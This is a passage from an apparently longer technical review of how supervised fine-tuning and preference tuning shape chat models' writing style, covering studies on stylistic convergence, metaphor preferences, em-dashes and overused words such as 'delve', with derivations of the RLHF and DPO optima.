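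Embeddings capture similarity of meaning better than similarity of form. Qiu and colleagues asked people to rate how similar pairs of answers were in each respect. The similarity of the answers' embeddings had a correlation of 0.42 with the ratings for meaning. Its correlation with the ratings for form was only 0.14, which was not statistically significant. Studies that use such embeddings to show that chat models are becoming alike therefore mostly measure what the models say rather than their style.

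The same contrast appears among 18 finished chat models. For each feature, Qiu and colleagues calculated a score that is 1 if two different models differ no more than two answers from one model do, and 0 if they differ as much as randomly chosen answers to any prompts:

*N* = (*D*<sub>random</sub> − *D*<sub>between</sub>) / (*D*<sub>random</sub> − *D*<sub>within</sub>)

For meaning, the average distances were 0.895 for random answers, 0.176 between models and 0.101 within a model, so *N* = 0.719 / 0.794 = 0.91. *N* was 0.72 for the mix of parts of speech, which is closer than meaning to what Biber features measure, and only about 0.1 for stock openings and closings. Chat models share much of their grammar but open and close their answers very differently. The comparison includes no human answers, so it can't show whether this shared grammar is specific to chat models.

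Models released from 2024 to 2026 also show no general convergence in form. Qiu and colleagues compared one model from each of five families per year. Of the features that changed significantly, answers from the same model became more alike on 17 of 22, while answers from different models became less alike on 14 of 21.

### Which stage changes the most

| Study | Measure | Model | Stage with the largest change |
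|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Distance from *New Yorker* style | OLMo 32B | SFT, with DPO close behind |
| Li and colleagues | Spread of style across *New Yorker* stories, with the instruction | OLMo 32B | SFT and DPO equally |
| Li and colleagues | Spread of style among continuations of one opening | OLMo 32B | DPO |
| Karouzos and colleagues | Variety of meaning | OLMo 3 7B Think | SFT |
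| Karouzos and colleagues | Variety of meaning | OLMo 3 7B Instruct | SFT if measured from the base model, but DPO caused the largest loss in its own training |
| Yang | Branching factor | OLMo 2 7B | SFT |
| Yang | Branching factor | OLMo 2 13B | DPO |
| Yang | Branching factor | RLHFlow | SFT |
| Qiu and colleagues | Difference in meaning between two models | OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B | DPO, counting only changes after SFT |

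The studies largely agree that RLVR adds little after SFT and DPO. They disagree about SFT and DPO. Either could plausibly narrow a model's style, since SFT trains on a limited range of example answers and DPO strengthens the wordings that raters prefer.

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of starting point. The base model usually receives a different prompt from the later checkpoints, so any effect of the prompt looks like an effect of SFT. In the *New Yorker* test, the prompt difference accounted for most of the apparent loss of spread. Comparisons between SFT and DPO avoid this problem, so they give clearer evidence that DPO narrows style, even where DPO's measured effect is smaller.

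The relative size of each loss also depends on how researchers express it. OLMo 3 Instruct's SFT checkpoint had 38 percentage points less variety than the base model, and DPO removed another 23. Only 62 points were left before DPO, so it removed 37% of the remaining variety, almost the same proportion as the earlier 38% loss.

Training data probably explains much of the rest. SFT on answers from two teachers had already removed most of Think's variety, leaving little for DPO to remove. The reversal between the two sizes of OLMo 2 is harder to explain. Yang suggests that the effect of each stage depends on the model's size and training details, but with only one model of each size, the reversal could also be due to chance. Training a base model with DPO alone, as the OLMo developers did with reinforcement learning for RL-Zero, would show how much DPO changes a model's style without SFT before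 it. None of these four studies includes such a model.

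## What supervised fine-tuning adds and what it brings out

For a prompt *x* and an example answer with tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, SFT lowers this loss, where *P* is the probability that the model gives to a token:

Loss = −[ln *P*(*y*₁ | *x*) + ln *P*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + … + ln *P*(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁)]

A token adds little to the loss if the model already gave it a high probability. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia and the example answer is "Certainly! The capital is Canberra." A base model might give "Certainly" a probability of 2% and "Canberra" 90%. They add 3.9 and 0.1 to the loss, so this example mostly trains the model to open with "Certainly". The loss doesn't separate style from content, and if a base model already gives the correct facts a high probability, much of what remains to be learned is wording.

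SFT could produce a chat style in two ways. It could teach the model the style of the example answers, or it could make the model use a style it already knows more often. Suppose a base model writes like a reference book 10% of the time, with 40 nominalizations per 1,000 words, and in an everyday style the rest of the time, with 18. Its average is 20.2. If SFT raises the share of reference-book writing to 90%, the average rises to 37.8, although the model has learned no new style.

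Experiments should help show whether SFT teaches a model a new style or selects one it learned in pretraining. Counting nominalizations can't settle this. If SFT only selects a style, a few examples should be enough, a suitable prompt should have a similar effect on the base model, and a style absent from pretraining should be hard to produce. If SFT teaches a style, the model should adopt whatever style the fine-tuning examples have, even one absent from pretraining.

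### Answers written by other chat models

Many of the example answers come from earlier chat models. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is an unusually well-documented case. According to *The Value of Not Knowing* (2026), the SFT mixture for its Instruct version has about 2.15 million examples. *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' report, describes replacing the answers that came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1, so Olmo 3 learned partly by imitating an OpenAI model. The mixture also includes examples of following precise instructions and of calling other programs.

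Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on answers from the same chat model can make different companies' models alike, even if the companies never cooperate. Over many examples, the SFT loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match those of whoever wrote the answers, so each company is training its model to imitate that chat model, including its habits of wording.

Sun and colleagues showed the effect directly by training Llama and Gemma on the same ChatGPT dialogues, after which a classifier could barely tell the two apart. Their results for Phi-4, which was trained on a large amount of model-written text, are consistent with it. A classifier trained without Phi-4's answers attributed most of them to ChatGPT or DeepSeek. Similarly, a classifier trained on Phi-4's answers but not DeepSeek's attributed 76.0% of DeepSeek's answers to Phi-4, and one trained on Phi-4's but not ChatGPT's attributed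 55.9% of ChatGPT's answers to Phi-4. As with Grok, these attributions identify the most similar model among those in the classifier's training data but don't measure how similar it was.

Models trained on the same data still differ. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) describes three models of different sizes trained from scratch on the same text. Given a text, a neural network identified which model wrote it 55.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. A simpler classifier that used only the frequencies of single words reached 39.0%. Both classifiers were more accurate on models from different families, so training data probably accounts for much of what distinguishes models.

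### Training chat models on human writing

If SFT teaches style, training a chat model on human text should bring its writing closer to that text. Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, tested this on four chat models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B. They fine-tuned each on either 800 or 2,000 human tweets from 2019. They had the original and fine-tuned versions write tweets on topics such as climate change and Brexit, and compared the output with 11,000 human tweets on the same topics. All the human tweets predate ChatGPT.

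The table gives the results for GPT-4o as a rank-biserial correlation. Every model tweet is paired with every human tweet, and the score is the share of pairs in which the model's tweet has more of the feature, minus the share in which the human's does. It runs from −1 to 1, and Dawkins and colleagues treat anything between −0.1 and 0.1 as no effect.

| Feature | Original GPT-4o | After training on human tweets |
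|---|---|---|
| Emojis | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| Length | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Contractions | 0.39 | −0.02 |
| Adverbs | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| Verbs of thought, such as "believe" | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| First-person pronouns | 0.21 | −0.03 |
| Nominalizations | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Mentions of other users | −0.47 | 0.11 |
| Hashtags | 0.26 | −0.29 |
| Ratio of capitals to lowercase letters | −0.15 | −0.18 |

The differences in grammar nearly disappeared, but hashtags went from too many to too few, and the use of capitals hardly changed. Differences that the features don't capture also remained. A classifier trained on tweets from GPT-4o fine-tuned on 2,000 examples could still tell them from human ones 71.6% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the original model.

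The original GPT-4o overused contractions and first-person pronouns here, although it underused both when it continued human texts in HAP-E. The prompt probably explains the difference, because it asked for a "casual, social media style". GPT-4o seems to have exaggerated that style, so it again differed greatly from human writing, but in a different direction.

These results show that SFT does not inherently make text less human. Training on tweets, with a few thousand examples at most, undid much of the effect of GPT-4o's earlier post-training. If SFT pulled models toward a chat style whatever the examples, it would have preserved or widened the gap. The results don't show which stage of the earlier post-training gave GPT-4o its style. They also don't rule out selection, since GPT-4o's pretraining data probably included many tweets and fine-tuning may only have brought out a style the model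 had already learned.

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) did a similar experiment with literary prose. They bought the complete works of 30 living authors, divided them into excerpts of 250 to 650 words, and had GPT-4o describe what happens in each excerpt. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn the descriptions back into the author's own words.

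For comparison, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro imitated 50 authors without further training. Their prompts contained 20 excerpts from the author and a description of the author's style. Graduate students of creative writing received the same material and wrote their own imitations. Readers who also had graduate training in creative writing then judged which of two excerpts was closer to the author's style, without knowing who had written them. They strongly preferred the human excerpts to those from models that had only been prompted, but chose the fine-tuned models' excerpts over human ones about 74% of the time.

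The detector Pangram also flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. That 3% is as low as the rates Anand and colleagues found for base models, which suggests that training on human prose removed most of what the detector recognizes as chat style. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the prompted excerpts came from three companies' models and the fine-tuned ones only from GPT-4o, but that could hardly explain such a large difference.

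Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the change partly to clichés. Among the prompted excerpts, cliché density accounted for 16.4% of the link between the detector's score and the trained readers' preferences. After fine-tuning, it accounted for 1.3%, which was not statistically significant. This evidence is indirect because the percentages describe how far clichés explain the readers' choices, not how many clichés the texts contained.

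Chat models kept their usual style when the prompt included twenty excerpts from an author, but not when they were fine-tuned on the author's books. Post-training had evidently made the chat style hard to override with examples. After fine-tuning, authors with many books were no easier to imitate than authors with few. This is consistent with fine-tuning selecting a style the model already knows, since the model would need only enough text to recognize which style to use. It is also consistent with fine-tuning teaching the style, if even the smallest collection was large enough to learn from.

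### What the base model already prefers

The idea that post-training mostly selects from what a model has already learned is called the superficial alignment hypothesis. In Laubrock's (2026) summary in *Represented but misread*, a model acquires its knowledge in pretraining, and post-training mainly teaches it the format and style of its responses. If so, SFT should change what a model does with a text more than how the network encodes it.

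Laubrock tested this by having six base models and their post-trained versions judge whether German texts were written by people or by AI. He trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the answer from a base model's internal states. The same probes worked almost as well on the states in which the post-trained model encoded the text. The models' own answers changed much more, and in the two models with checkpoints, they changed during SFT. However, swapping layers between checkpoints traced this change largely to the early layers, so it was not confined to the last steps of processing. The experiment also tested only judgments about texts, and a model could learn to write differently while encoding what it reads in the same way.

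Chat models often answer a request for a metaphor about time with "Time is a river". In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) tested whether SFT creates such preferences or reveals ones the base model already had.

In one experiment, the Llama 3.1 8B base model was trained on 950 general examples from LIMA, a small supervised fine-tuning dataset, and 30 metaphors of the form "[topic] is a [image]". None of the metaphors used the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or the images that models tend to choose for them. The trained model then wrote 100 metaphors on each topic. It had a clear favorite image for four of the five: a river for time, a photograph for nostalgia, a shadow for doubt and a map for language. Its metaphors for hope were more varied. Since the training examples contained none of these images, the preferences must have come from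 pretraining.

Next, the researchers added one metaphor on each test topic to the training data. The image in that metaphor then appeared in 48% to 92% of the model's new metaphors if it was already the model's most common image, but in only 1% to 12% if it was the sixth most common. They also tried implausible food images, such as "Time is a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon". Adding one food metaphor per topic had no visible effect, and the model still compared time to a river in 48% of its metaphors about time.

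Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can reveal and strengthen a preference but not introduce one. This is too strong, because in their next experiment the model learned the sandwich metaphor when they put five to seven copies of it into the training data. The experiment shows that a rare and unlikely idea is hard to teach, but a habit of style can be much more common in a real SFT mixture. Seven copies are about 0.7% of this small dataset. The same share of Olmo 3's mixture would be about 15,000 examples, and a general habit such as opening with "Certainly" or adding participial clauses could easily occur in more answers than that.

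The 30 examples may also have taught the model more than a format. Claude wrote them after the researchers asked it for creative metaphors, and the researchers refined them over several rounds. Each example follows its image with a long elaboration, and so do the trained model's metaphors, such as "Time is a river that flows through us, carrying pieces of our past". The river image may have come from the base model and the sentence structure from Claude's examples.

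### Making a base model answer like an assistant

If the preferences are already in the base model, a prompt should be able to reveal them without further training. Fortier and colleagues tried this with three base models. The simplest prompt, "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", produced varied images, including a rubber band and a worm. Another version put "Sure! Happy to help." in front. The table shows the most common image for each topic with this second version, and how often it appeared.

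| Base model | Time | Doubt | Language | Nostalgia | Hope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | River, 87% | Shadow, 51% | Bridge, 21% | Time machine, 30% | Light, 33% |
| Olmo 3 7B | Thief, 85% | Shadow, 30% | Bridge, 56% | Blanket, 31% | Candle, 29% |
| Qwen3 8B | Thief, 76% | Shadow, 37% | Bridge, 43% | Ghost, 16% | Lighthouse, 34% |

A few words typical of an assistant made the base models' metaphors much more uniform. All three models, each from a different developer, also preferred the same images for doubt and language. Shared pretraining text could therefore make chat models alike even if their SFT examples had nothing in common.

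The same model can show different preferences depending on the prompt. The researchers gave the Llama model three example metaphors instead of an assistant's opening. When the examples were well known, 82% of the model's metaphors compared time to a river. With less conventional examples, this fell to 27%, and most of the remaining metaphors were spread over 26 other images. Llama most often compared language to a bridge as a base model and to a map after SFT. A base model therefore has several sets of preferences, and SFT examples may help determine which set the chat model uses.

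This is good evidence of selection for ideas, but not much evidence about grammar. "Time is a river" and "Time, like a river, keeps on moving, carrying everything away" contain the same image, but only the second has a participial clause. Fortier and colleagues counted images and compared the meanings of whole answers using embeddings, which Qiu and colleagues found capture form poorly. A comparable test of grammar would add "Sure! Happy to help." to a base model's prompt and count Biber features in what follows. Milička and colleagues found that a long assistant prompt changed GPT-3.5's style, which suggests that such a test might show an effect, but GPT-3.5 was already a chat model.

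### Four pairs and a p-value

A stronger claim is that chat style arises before post-training. In *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, Mahapatra (2026) gave base and chat models the same essay prompts, such as a request for a detailed analysis of remote work. He counted 24 features, including headers, bullet points, semicolons and phrases like "delve into". For each feature, he divided its rate in the model's essays by its rate in a reference collection of text, then averaged the 24 ratios. A model that matched the collection on every feature would score 1.

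| Pair | Base model | Chat model | Change | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 8.08 | 104.60 | +1,194% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.97 | 10.87 | +174% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.39 | 10.64 | −14% | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.94 | 6.98 | +138% | 0.46 |

Since none of the differences is statistically significant, Mahapatra concludes that post-training does not cause the "AI voice". He proposes instead that it comes from what people ask models to write. Pretraining data includes every kind of text, but people mostly ask models for explanations, which have more headers and lists than text in general. A model's writing may differ from its training data for that reason alone.

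The context shift is plausible, but the *p*-values cannot show that base and chat models are the same. A *p*-value of 0.26 means that if there were no true difference, a difference at least this large would occur by chance 26% of the time. To support equality, a researcher would have to decide in advance how small a difference is negligible, then show that the true difference is probably smaller. An increase of 1,194% does not meet this standard.

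The *p*-value for OLMo is high because the ratios vary so much across the 24 features. The chat version's ratio for headers is about 2,097, which contributes 2,097 / 24 = 87 to its average of 104.6. A large change in one feature raises the standard error as well as the average. In the extreme case, where one feature changes by *d* and the other 23 don't change, the average change and its standard error are both *d*/24. A paired *t*-test divides one by the other, so *t* is always 1 and *p* is about 0.33, whether headers become twice or a million times as common.

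The ratio for headers is misleading because it depends heavily on the reference collection. Mahapatra compared the OLMo models with Dolma, a collection they were trained on, and most of the other models with an older collection called the Pile. Headers are about 800 times as common in the Pile sample as in the Dolma sample. Measured against the Pile, the OLMo chat model's ratio for headers would have been about 2.6 instead of 2,097. Changing the reference collection therefore changes the ratio far more than most of the differences between models in the table.

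Averaging ratios also hides features that become rarer. If a model stops using semicolons, its ratio for them falls from 1 to 0, which lowers the average by only 0.04. Taking the logarithm of each ratio would give equal weight to a tenfold increase and a tenfold decrease. Testing each feature separately across the 1,000 texts from each model would be more sensitive than treating the 24 features as the sample.

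Some pairs make better comparisons than others. The Mistral base model is version 0.3 and the chat model is version 0.2, so they differ in more than post-training. In the Llama 3.1 pair, the base model has a high score of 12.39 points, but 7.4 of those come from the phrase "delve into", which it used at about 178 times the Pile's rate.

Because the prompts asked for essays and the reference collections contain every kind of text, the scores mostly mix model style with the difference between essays and other writing. Human essays on the same 15 prompts would separate the two. The study shows that a base model can produce some features of chat style when given a request typical of chat. But three of the four chat models scored higher than their base versions, so the study gives no good reason to doubt that post-training adds to those features.

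### Em-dashes in one pair

Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, similarly proposes that models' use of the em-dash comes from both pretraining and post-training. Much of the web's technical writing uses Markdown, a notation for headers, lists and bold text, in which dashes mark divisions. Freeburg argues that models learn from this text to use dashes as dividers, and that post-training then strengthens or weakens the habit.

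To test this, he had the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B write essays on ten topics. The base model used four em-dashes in 8,186 words, or 0.49 per 1,000. The chat model used none in 9,241 words. If both versions used em-dashes equally often, all four would fall in the base model's text about 5% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because a writer who uses one em-dash in an essay often uses another.

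The chat model's em-dash rate is more certain than the base model's, because two Llama chat models in Freeburg's other tests produced about 40,000 words with no em-dashes. Human essays averaged 3.23 per 1,000 words, so the base model was already well below people, and post-training seems to have lowered its rate slightly more. The base model's essays also contained 28 headers, lists and similar formatting elements, while the chat model's contained five.

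Llama is the only model Freeburg could test in both base and chat versions, and its post-training removed the em-dash habit. His comparison of chat models makes it likely that other companies' training strengthened it. With no formatting instructions, GPT-4.1 used 10.62 em-dashes per 1,000 words, Claude Opus 4.6 used 9.09 and GPT-5.4 used 1.43. Such large differences are hard to explain by pretraining alone if the models were trained on much of the same web text. Freeburg attributes them to RLHF, but the Llama comparison covers all of post-training, so SFT examples with few or many em-dashes could also have caused them.

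### Chat-model text in pretraining data

For base models trained since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, it is hard to tell whether fine-tuning teaches a style or selects one the model had already learned. Their pretraining data may include chat-model text from the web, which they would learn to predict like any other writing.

A small amount of chat-model text in the training data can strongly affect how a base model continues certain prompts. Suppose chat models wrote 1% of a million training documents, and "Sure! Happy to help" appears in 1 in 100 of their documents but only 1 in 100,000 of the others. The phrase then appears in 100 documents by chat models and about 10 by people. A base model that has learned these proportions will continue the phrase like a chat model about 91% of the time, but it will almost never write that way after the opening of a novel.

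This could explain why the Llama 3 base models used most grammatical features at human rates when they continued human texts, yet the closely related Llama 3.1 base model converged on a few metaphors after an assistant's greeting. The models would have imitated people when continuing human texts and assistants when continuing the greeting. Qwen3's metaphors converged with less prompting than those of the other base models, and Fortier and colleagues similarly suggest that its pretraining data may have included more text like that of chat models.

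Mahapatra's results for "delve into" also fit this explanation. The Llama 3.1 8B base model used the phrase more than any of the other 12 models, including its own chat version. Pythia, a small base model trained on the Pile, which dates from 2020, had the lowest average score, at 1.13. But Mahapatra compared Pythia with the Pile itself, which gave it an advantage. The phrase's rate in the Pile sample is also based on fewer than 20 occurrences.

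Chat-model text in a base model's training data can lead researchers to understate the effect of post-training, to a degree that depends on the prompt. When base models continue human stories or news articles, this text probably has little effect, and the measured gap between base and chat models should be nearly right. When researchers use assistant-style prompts, the base model may imitate other chat models, and researchers could understate the effect substantially. Such imitation could also make base models from different companies seem naturally alike when they have all been trained on ChatGPT's answers.

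Chat-model text in the pretraining data also makes it harder to tell where a style that SFT selects came from. If SFT brings out a style that the base model learned from ChatGPT's answers on the web, the style was present before SFT, but OpenAI's post-training may still have created it. A better test would repeat Fortier and colleagues' experiment with base models whose data predates ChatGPT, such as Pythia or davinci-002. If "Sure! Happy to help" also made these models' metaphors converge, human text would be enough to explain the shared preferences. If it did not, the result would be harder to interpret, because older models are less capable and might not follow the cue.

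## How preference tuning favours some wordings

Preference tuning usually starts from a model's SFT version and mostly changes how often the model uses wordings it already produces. Because of the mathematics of RLHF, even a slight preference among raters can change those rates a great deal.

### From a preference to a probability

For a prompt *x*, let *π*<sub>ref</sub>(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the starting model gives to an answer *y*, and let *r*(*x*, *y*) be the reward for that answer. RLHF looks for the model *π* that makes this quantity as large as possible:

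average of *r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* × average of ln [*π*(*y* | *x*) / *π*<sub>ref</sub>(*y* | *x*)]

Both averages are over answers that the new model writes. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two models are identical and grows as they differ more. The number *β* sets how heavily training penalizes that difference.

Because *r* equals *β* ln exp(*r*/*β*), the two averages combine into one:

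−*β* × average of ln [*π*(*y* | *x*) / (*π*<sub>ref</sub>(*y* | *x*) exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/*β*))]

Apart from a constant, this is −*β* times the KL divergence between the new model and a distribution proportional to the expression in round brackets. It is largest when the two match, so the best possible model is

*π*\*(*y* | *x*) = *π*<sub>ref</sub>(*y* | *x*) exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/*β*) / *Z*(*x*)

where *Z*(*x*) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

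Suppose two answers are identical except that one uses a particular wording, and its reward is 0.2 higher. If *β* is 0.1, a common setting, training multiplies the odds of that wording by exp(0.2/0.1) = 7.4. If the starting model chose the wording 1% of the time, the trained model chooses it about 7% of the time.

A reward advantage of 0.2 is a weak preference. Reward models usually use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>))). An advantage of 0.2 therefore means that raters choose the wording 55% of the time. The table shows how much more common a wording that starts at 1% would become under different preferences.

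| Raters choose the wording | Share after tuning, *β* = 0.1 | Share after tuning, *β* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 52.4% of the time | 2.6% | 1.2% |
| 55% | 7% | 1.5% |
| 60% | 37% | 2.2% |
| 65% | 83% | 3.4% |

DPO aims at the same solution without a separate reward model. Rearranging the formula for *π*\* gives the reward as *β* ln (*π*\*/*π*<sub>ref</sub>) + *β* ln *Z*(*x*). The last term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. DPO can therefore put the chat model's own probabilities in place of the rewards and lower this loss for each pair:

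Loss = ln (1 + exp(−*d*)), where *d* = *β* ln [*π*(preferred) / *π*<sub>ref</sub>(preferred)] − *β* ln [*π*(rejected) / *π*<sub>ref</sub>(rejected)]

If raters choose a wording 55% of the time, the average loss is lowest when *d* is 0.2 in favor of that wording. With *β* at 0.1, the wording's odds must then be 7.4 times as high as in the starting model, the same as in RLHF.

Real training only approximates this solution because the number of judgments is limited, the reward model makes errors, and developers usually stop training before the model reaches the optimum. The formula is still useful for judging whether a measured preference is strong enough to explain a measured change in wording.

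### Familiar wordings and lost variety

Raters may also favor an answer simply because it is worded in a familiar way. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They connect it with findings in psychology that people tend to judge text as truer and better if it is easy to process. They write the reward as

*r*(*x*, *y*) = *r*<sub>true</sub>(*x*, *y*) + *α* ln *π*<sub>ref</sub>(*y* | *x*)

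where *r*<sub>true</sub> is how good the answer really is and *α* is how strongly raters favor typical text. Putting this reward into the solution above gives

*π*\*(*y* | *x*) ∝ *π*<sub>ref</sub>(*y* | *x*)<sup>1 + *α*/*β*</sup> exp(*r*<sub>true</sub>(*x*, *y*)/*β*)

If several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, so only the exponent changes their relative odds. With *α* at 0.5 and *β* at 0.1, the exponent is 6. If the starting model chooses between two wordings 60/40, the odds are 1.5, and tuning raises them to 1.5⁶, or about 11.4. The less common wording falls from 40% to about 8%, although no rater thought it was worse.

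Zhang and colleagues asked a chat model five times for a joke about cars, and it told the same one each time, about a car that got a flat tire from a fork in the road. When they asked for several jokes along with the probability of each, it gave five different ones. In one comparison, this kind of prompt recovered 66.8% of the base model's variety. So tuning had not erased the variety, but this doesn't test whether typicality bias caused the repetition, because it would be true whatever the cause.

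Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias using HelpSteer, a dataset of answers that people rated separately for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of equally correct answers and checked whether raters found the more typical answer more helpful. They estimated *α* at 0.57 using probabilities from the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, and at 0.65 using those from another base model, GLM 4.5. An answer one standard deviation more typical than the other in its pair had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of being rated more helpful. However, equally correct answers can differ in clarity, so some of the less typical ones may have been rated less helpful just because they were badly written.

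These values of *α* are on a different scale from the 0.5 in the example. Zhang and colleagues estimated *α* from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. In a 100-token answer, changing one word changes the average by a hundredth as much as the total. An *α* of 0.57 per token is then equivalent to 0.0057 in the formula, so the exponent is 1.057 instead of 6, and the 60/40 choice becomes about 61/39. Many such shifts could add up over a long answer, but the estimates imply much weaker sharpening than the example does.

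The bias seems to be widespread. In four more preference datasets, a base model assigned a higher probability to the preferred answer than to the rejected one in 54% to 62% of pairs. In one of these datasets, UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rather than people judged the answers, so a chat model acting as a rater may have a similar bias.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that collecting more judgments would not remove this bias, because it is part of what raters prefer and not a random error. Even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve it. The paper also reports that some models, on some datasets, give more varied answers than the text they should match, so tuning commonly reduces variety but does not always do so.

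### What sharpening leaves unexplained

Typicality bias can explain why a model's answers vary little, but it does not explain well why they differ from human writing. The bias sharpens the model's distribution, making common choices more common and rare choices rarer. A present participial clause is a rare choice in most sentences, so if a base model uses these clauses at the human rate, sharpening should usually make them rarer. GPT-4o instead used them at five times the human rate.

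Even a word that is rare overall can become more common through sharpening if it is the most likely choice in a particular context. Few sentences mention rivers, but "river" was the most common image when Fortier and colleagues had Llama write metaphors about time. Sharpening would not readily explain a noun-heavy style that appears in fiction, news and academic writing. To explain that style, either raters must reward particular features or the starting model must already differ from human writing.

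SFT can supply such a starting model. Suppose people use a wording 10% of the time and SFT has raised it to 60%. If the SFT model's usual wording is what raters find familiar, an exponent of 6 raises the figure to 92%, and preference tuning exaggerates a habit that SFT began. But Zhang and colleagues measured typicality with base models. If the base model also uses the wording 10% of the time, raters' taste for familiar text works against SFT. Preference tuning then multiplies the SFT odds of 1.5 by the base model's odds of 1/9 raised to the power *α*/*β* (5 here), and the wording practically vanishes. Typicality bias of this kind would pull a chat model back toward ordinary prose.

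Sharpening can make different companies' models more or less alike, depending on their starting preferences. Two models that both choose a wording 60% of the time agree with each other 52% of the time. If sharpening raises each wording's probability to the power of 6 and rescales the results to sum to 1, they agree 85% of the time. If one model prefers the first wording 60/40 and the other prefers the second by the same margin, agreement falls from 48% to 15%. This may partly explain why Qiu and colleagues found that two models came to say more similar things during DPO while their openings and closings did not converge. The two models' ideas probably came from similar web text, but SFT had given each its own stock phrases.

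### Whether raters prefer the overused words

If raters reward particular words, people should prefer texts that contain them. Juzek and Ward (2024) ran an early test of this in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*. They identified 21 words, including "delve" and "intricate", that GPT-3.5 overused and that had recently become much more common in scientific abstracts. They had GPT-3.5 write pairs of abstracts, one with at least three of these words and one with none, and recruited 201 people in India to choose between them.

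The 607 usable ratings showed no significant preference overall (*p* = 0.17). When "delve" was in the first sentence, participants preferred the other abstract. The method may have made the abstracts with the 21 words worse, since a model that has to use "surpasses" will use it even if it doesn't fit the paper.

Juzek and Ward (2025) improved the design in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*. They first looked for words that post-training might have promoted, by having the base and chat versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020. "Underscore" occurred 4.3 times per million words in the base model's text and 124.9 times in the chat model's. "Nuanced" had the largest proportional increase, from 0.6 to 51.4, but the size of that increase is very uncertain because 0.6 per million is only about one occurrence. The chat model used 814 words significantly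 more often than the base model did, and it used 813 of them significantly more often than the human authors did.

Next, the chat model wrote 500 abstracts from each of 50 keyword lists. Juzek and Ward kept those of about 100 words that contained none of the 21 notorious words from the earlier study. They scored the remaining 8,710 by their number of promoted words, giving more weight to words with larger increases. They then chose 30 pairs, each with a high-scoring and a low-scoring abstract from the same keywords. Because one model wrote both abstracts without instructions about vocabulary, these pairs were more natural than those in the 2024 experiment.

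AI companies often hire raters in the Global South, so Juzek and Ward recruited 400 participants from countries there where English is widely used. About 90% were from Africa. The researchers excluded almost half of them, mostly for failing attention checks, which left 4,039 ratings. Participants chose the abstract with more promoted words 52.4% of the time.

The evidence for this preference is weaker than it appears. A chi-square test gave *p* < 0.01, but that test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, even though each participant rated up to 20 pairs. Juzek and Ward also fitted a regression that allows for differences between participants and between pairs. It appears to confirm the result only because it tests whether the share differs from zero instead of from 50%. The regression's standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is only 1.5 standard errors above an even split,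 which is not statistically significant.

Even if the preference is real, it seems too small to explain the largest increases. With *β* at 0.1, a preference of 52.4% multiplies a wording's odds by 2.6. "Underscore" became 29 times as common, and an increase that large would require raters to choose it about 58% of the time. The raters who showed the 52.4% preference were also comparing abstracts that differed in many words, so their preference for any single word was probably smaller.

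"Nuanced" is particularly hard to explain by preference tuning. Participants chose the high-scoring abstract 54.5% of the time when it did not contain "nuanced", but only 46.6% when it did. They apparently disliked the word, even though its use had increased the most. Perhaps they had learned to associate it with AI, while the people who rated Llama's answers had not. SFT could also have promoted the word, although Juzek and Ward assume that instruction tuning does not cause overuse.

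Llama's actual raters may also have had stronger preferences than the study's participants. Juzek and Ward suggest that raters who skim unfamiliar text treat certain words as a sign of quality. If so, excluding participants who answered too fast or missed the attention checks could have removed many of the people with the strongest preferences.

### Raters and users

Raters and users may like different words. Juzek and Ward point out that raters tend to be young and live in the Global South, while most complaints about "delve" come from the Global North. A chat model could closely match its raters' taste and still irritate many of its users.

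Some commentators have suggested that "delve" comes from the English of countries where raters live, such as Nigeria. Juzek and Ward (2024) compared national varieties of English and found no sign that the 21 overused words were especially common in any of them, though most of the samples had only about a million words. Another possible explanation is that young raters may have favored newer vocabulary, since most of the overused words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. Neither experiment can separate the effects of age, dialect and hurried reading.

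The overuse can be reversed, whatever caused it. The updated version of *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) reports how GPT models change the vocabulary of human texts when they revise them. GPT-5 no longer overused most of the signature words, and in arXiv abstracts its odds of using "delve" were about 0.7 times the human odds. Raters may have grown tired of the word, or OpenAI may have decided to remove it from the training examples.

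### Formal words, long answers and formatting

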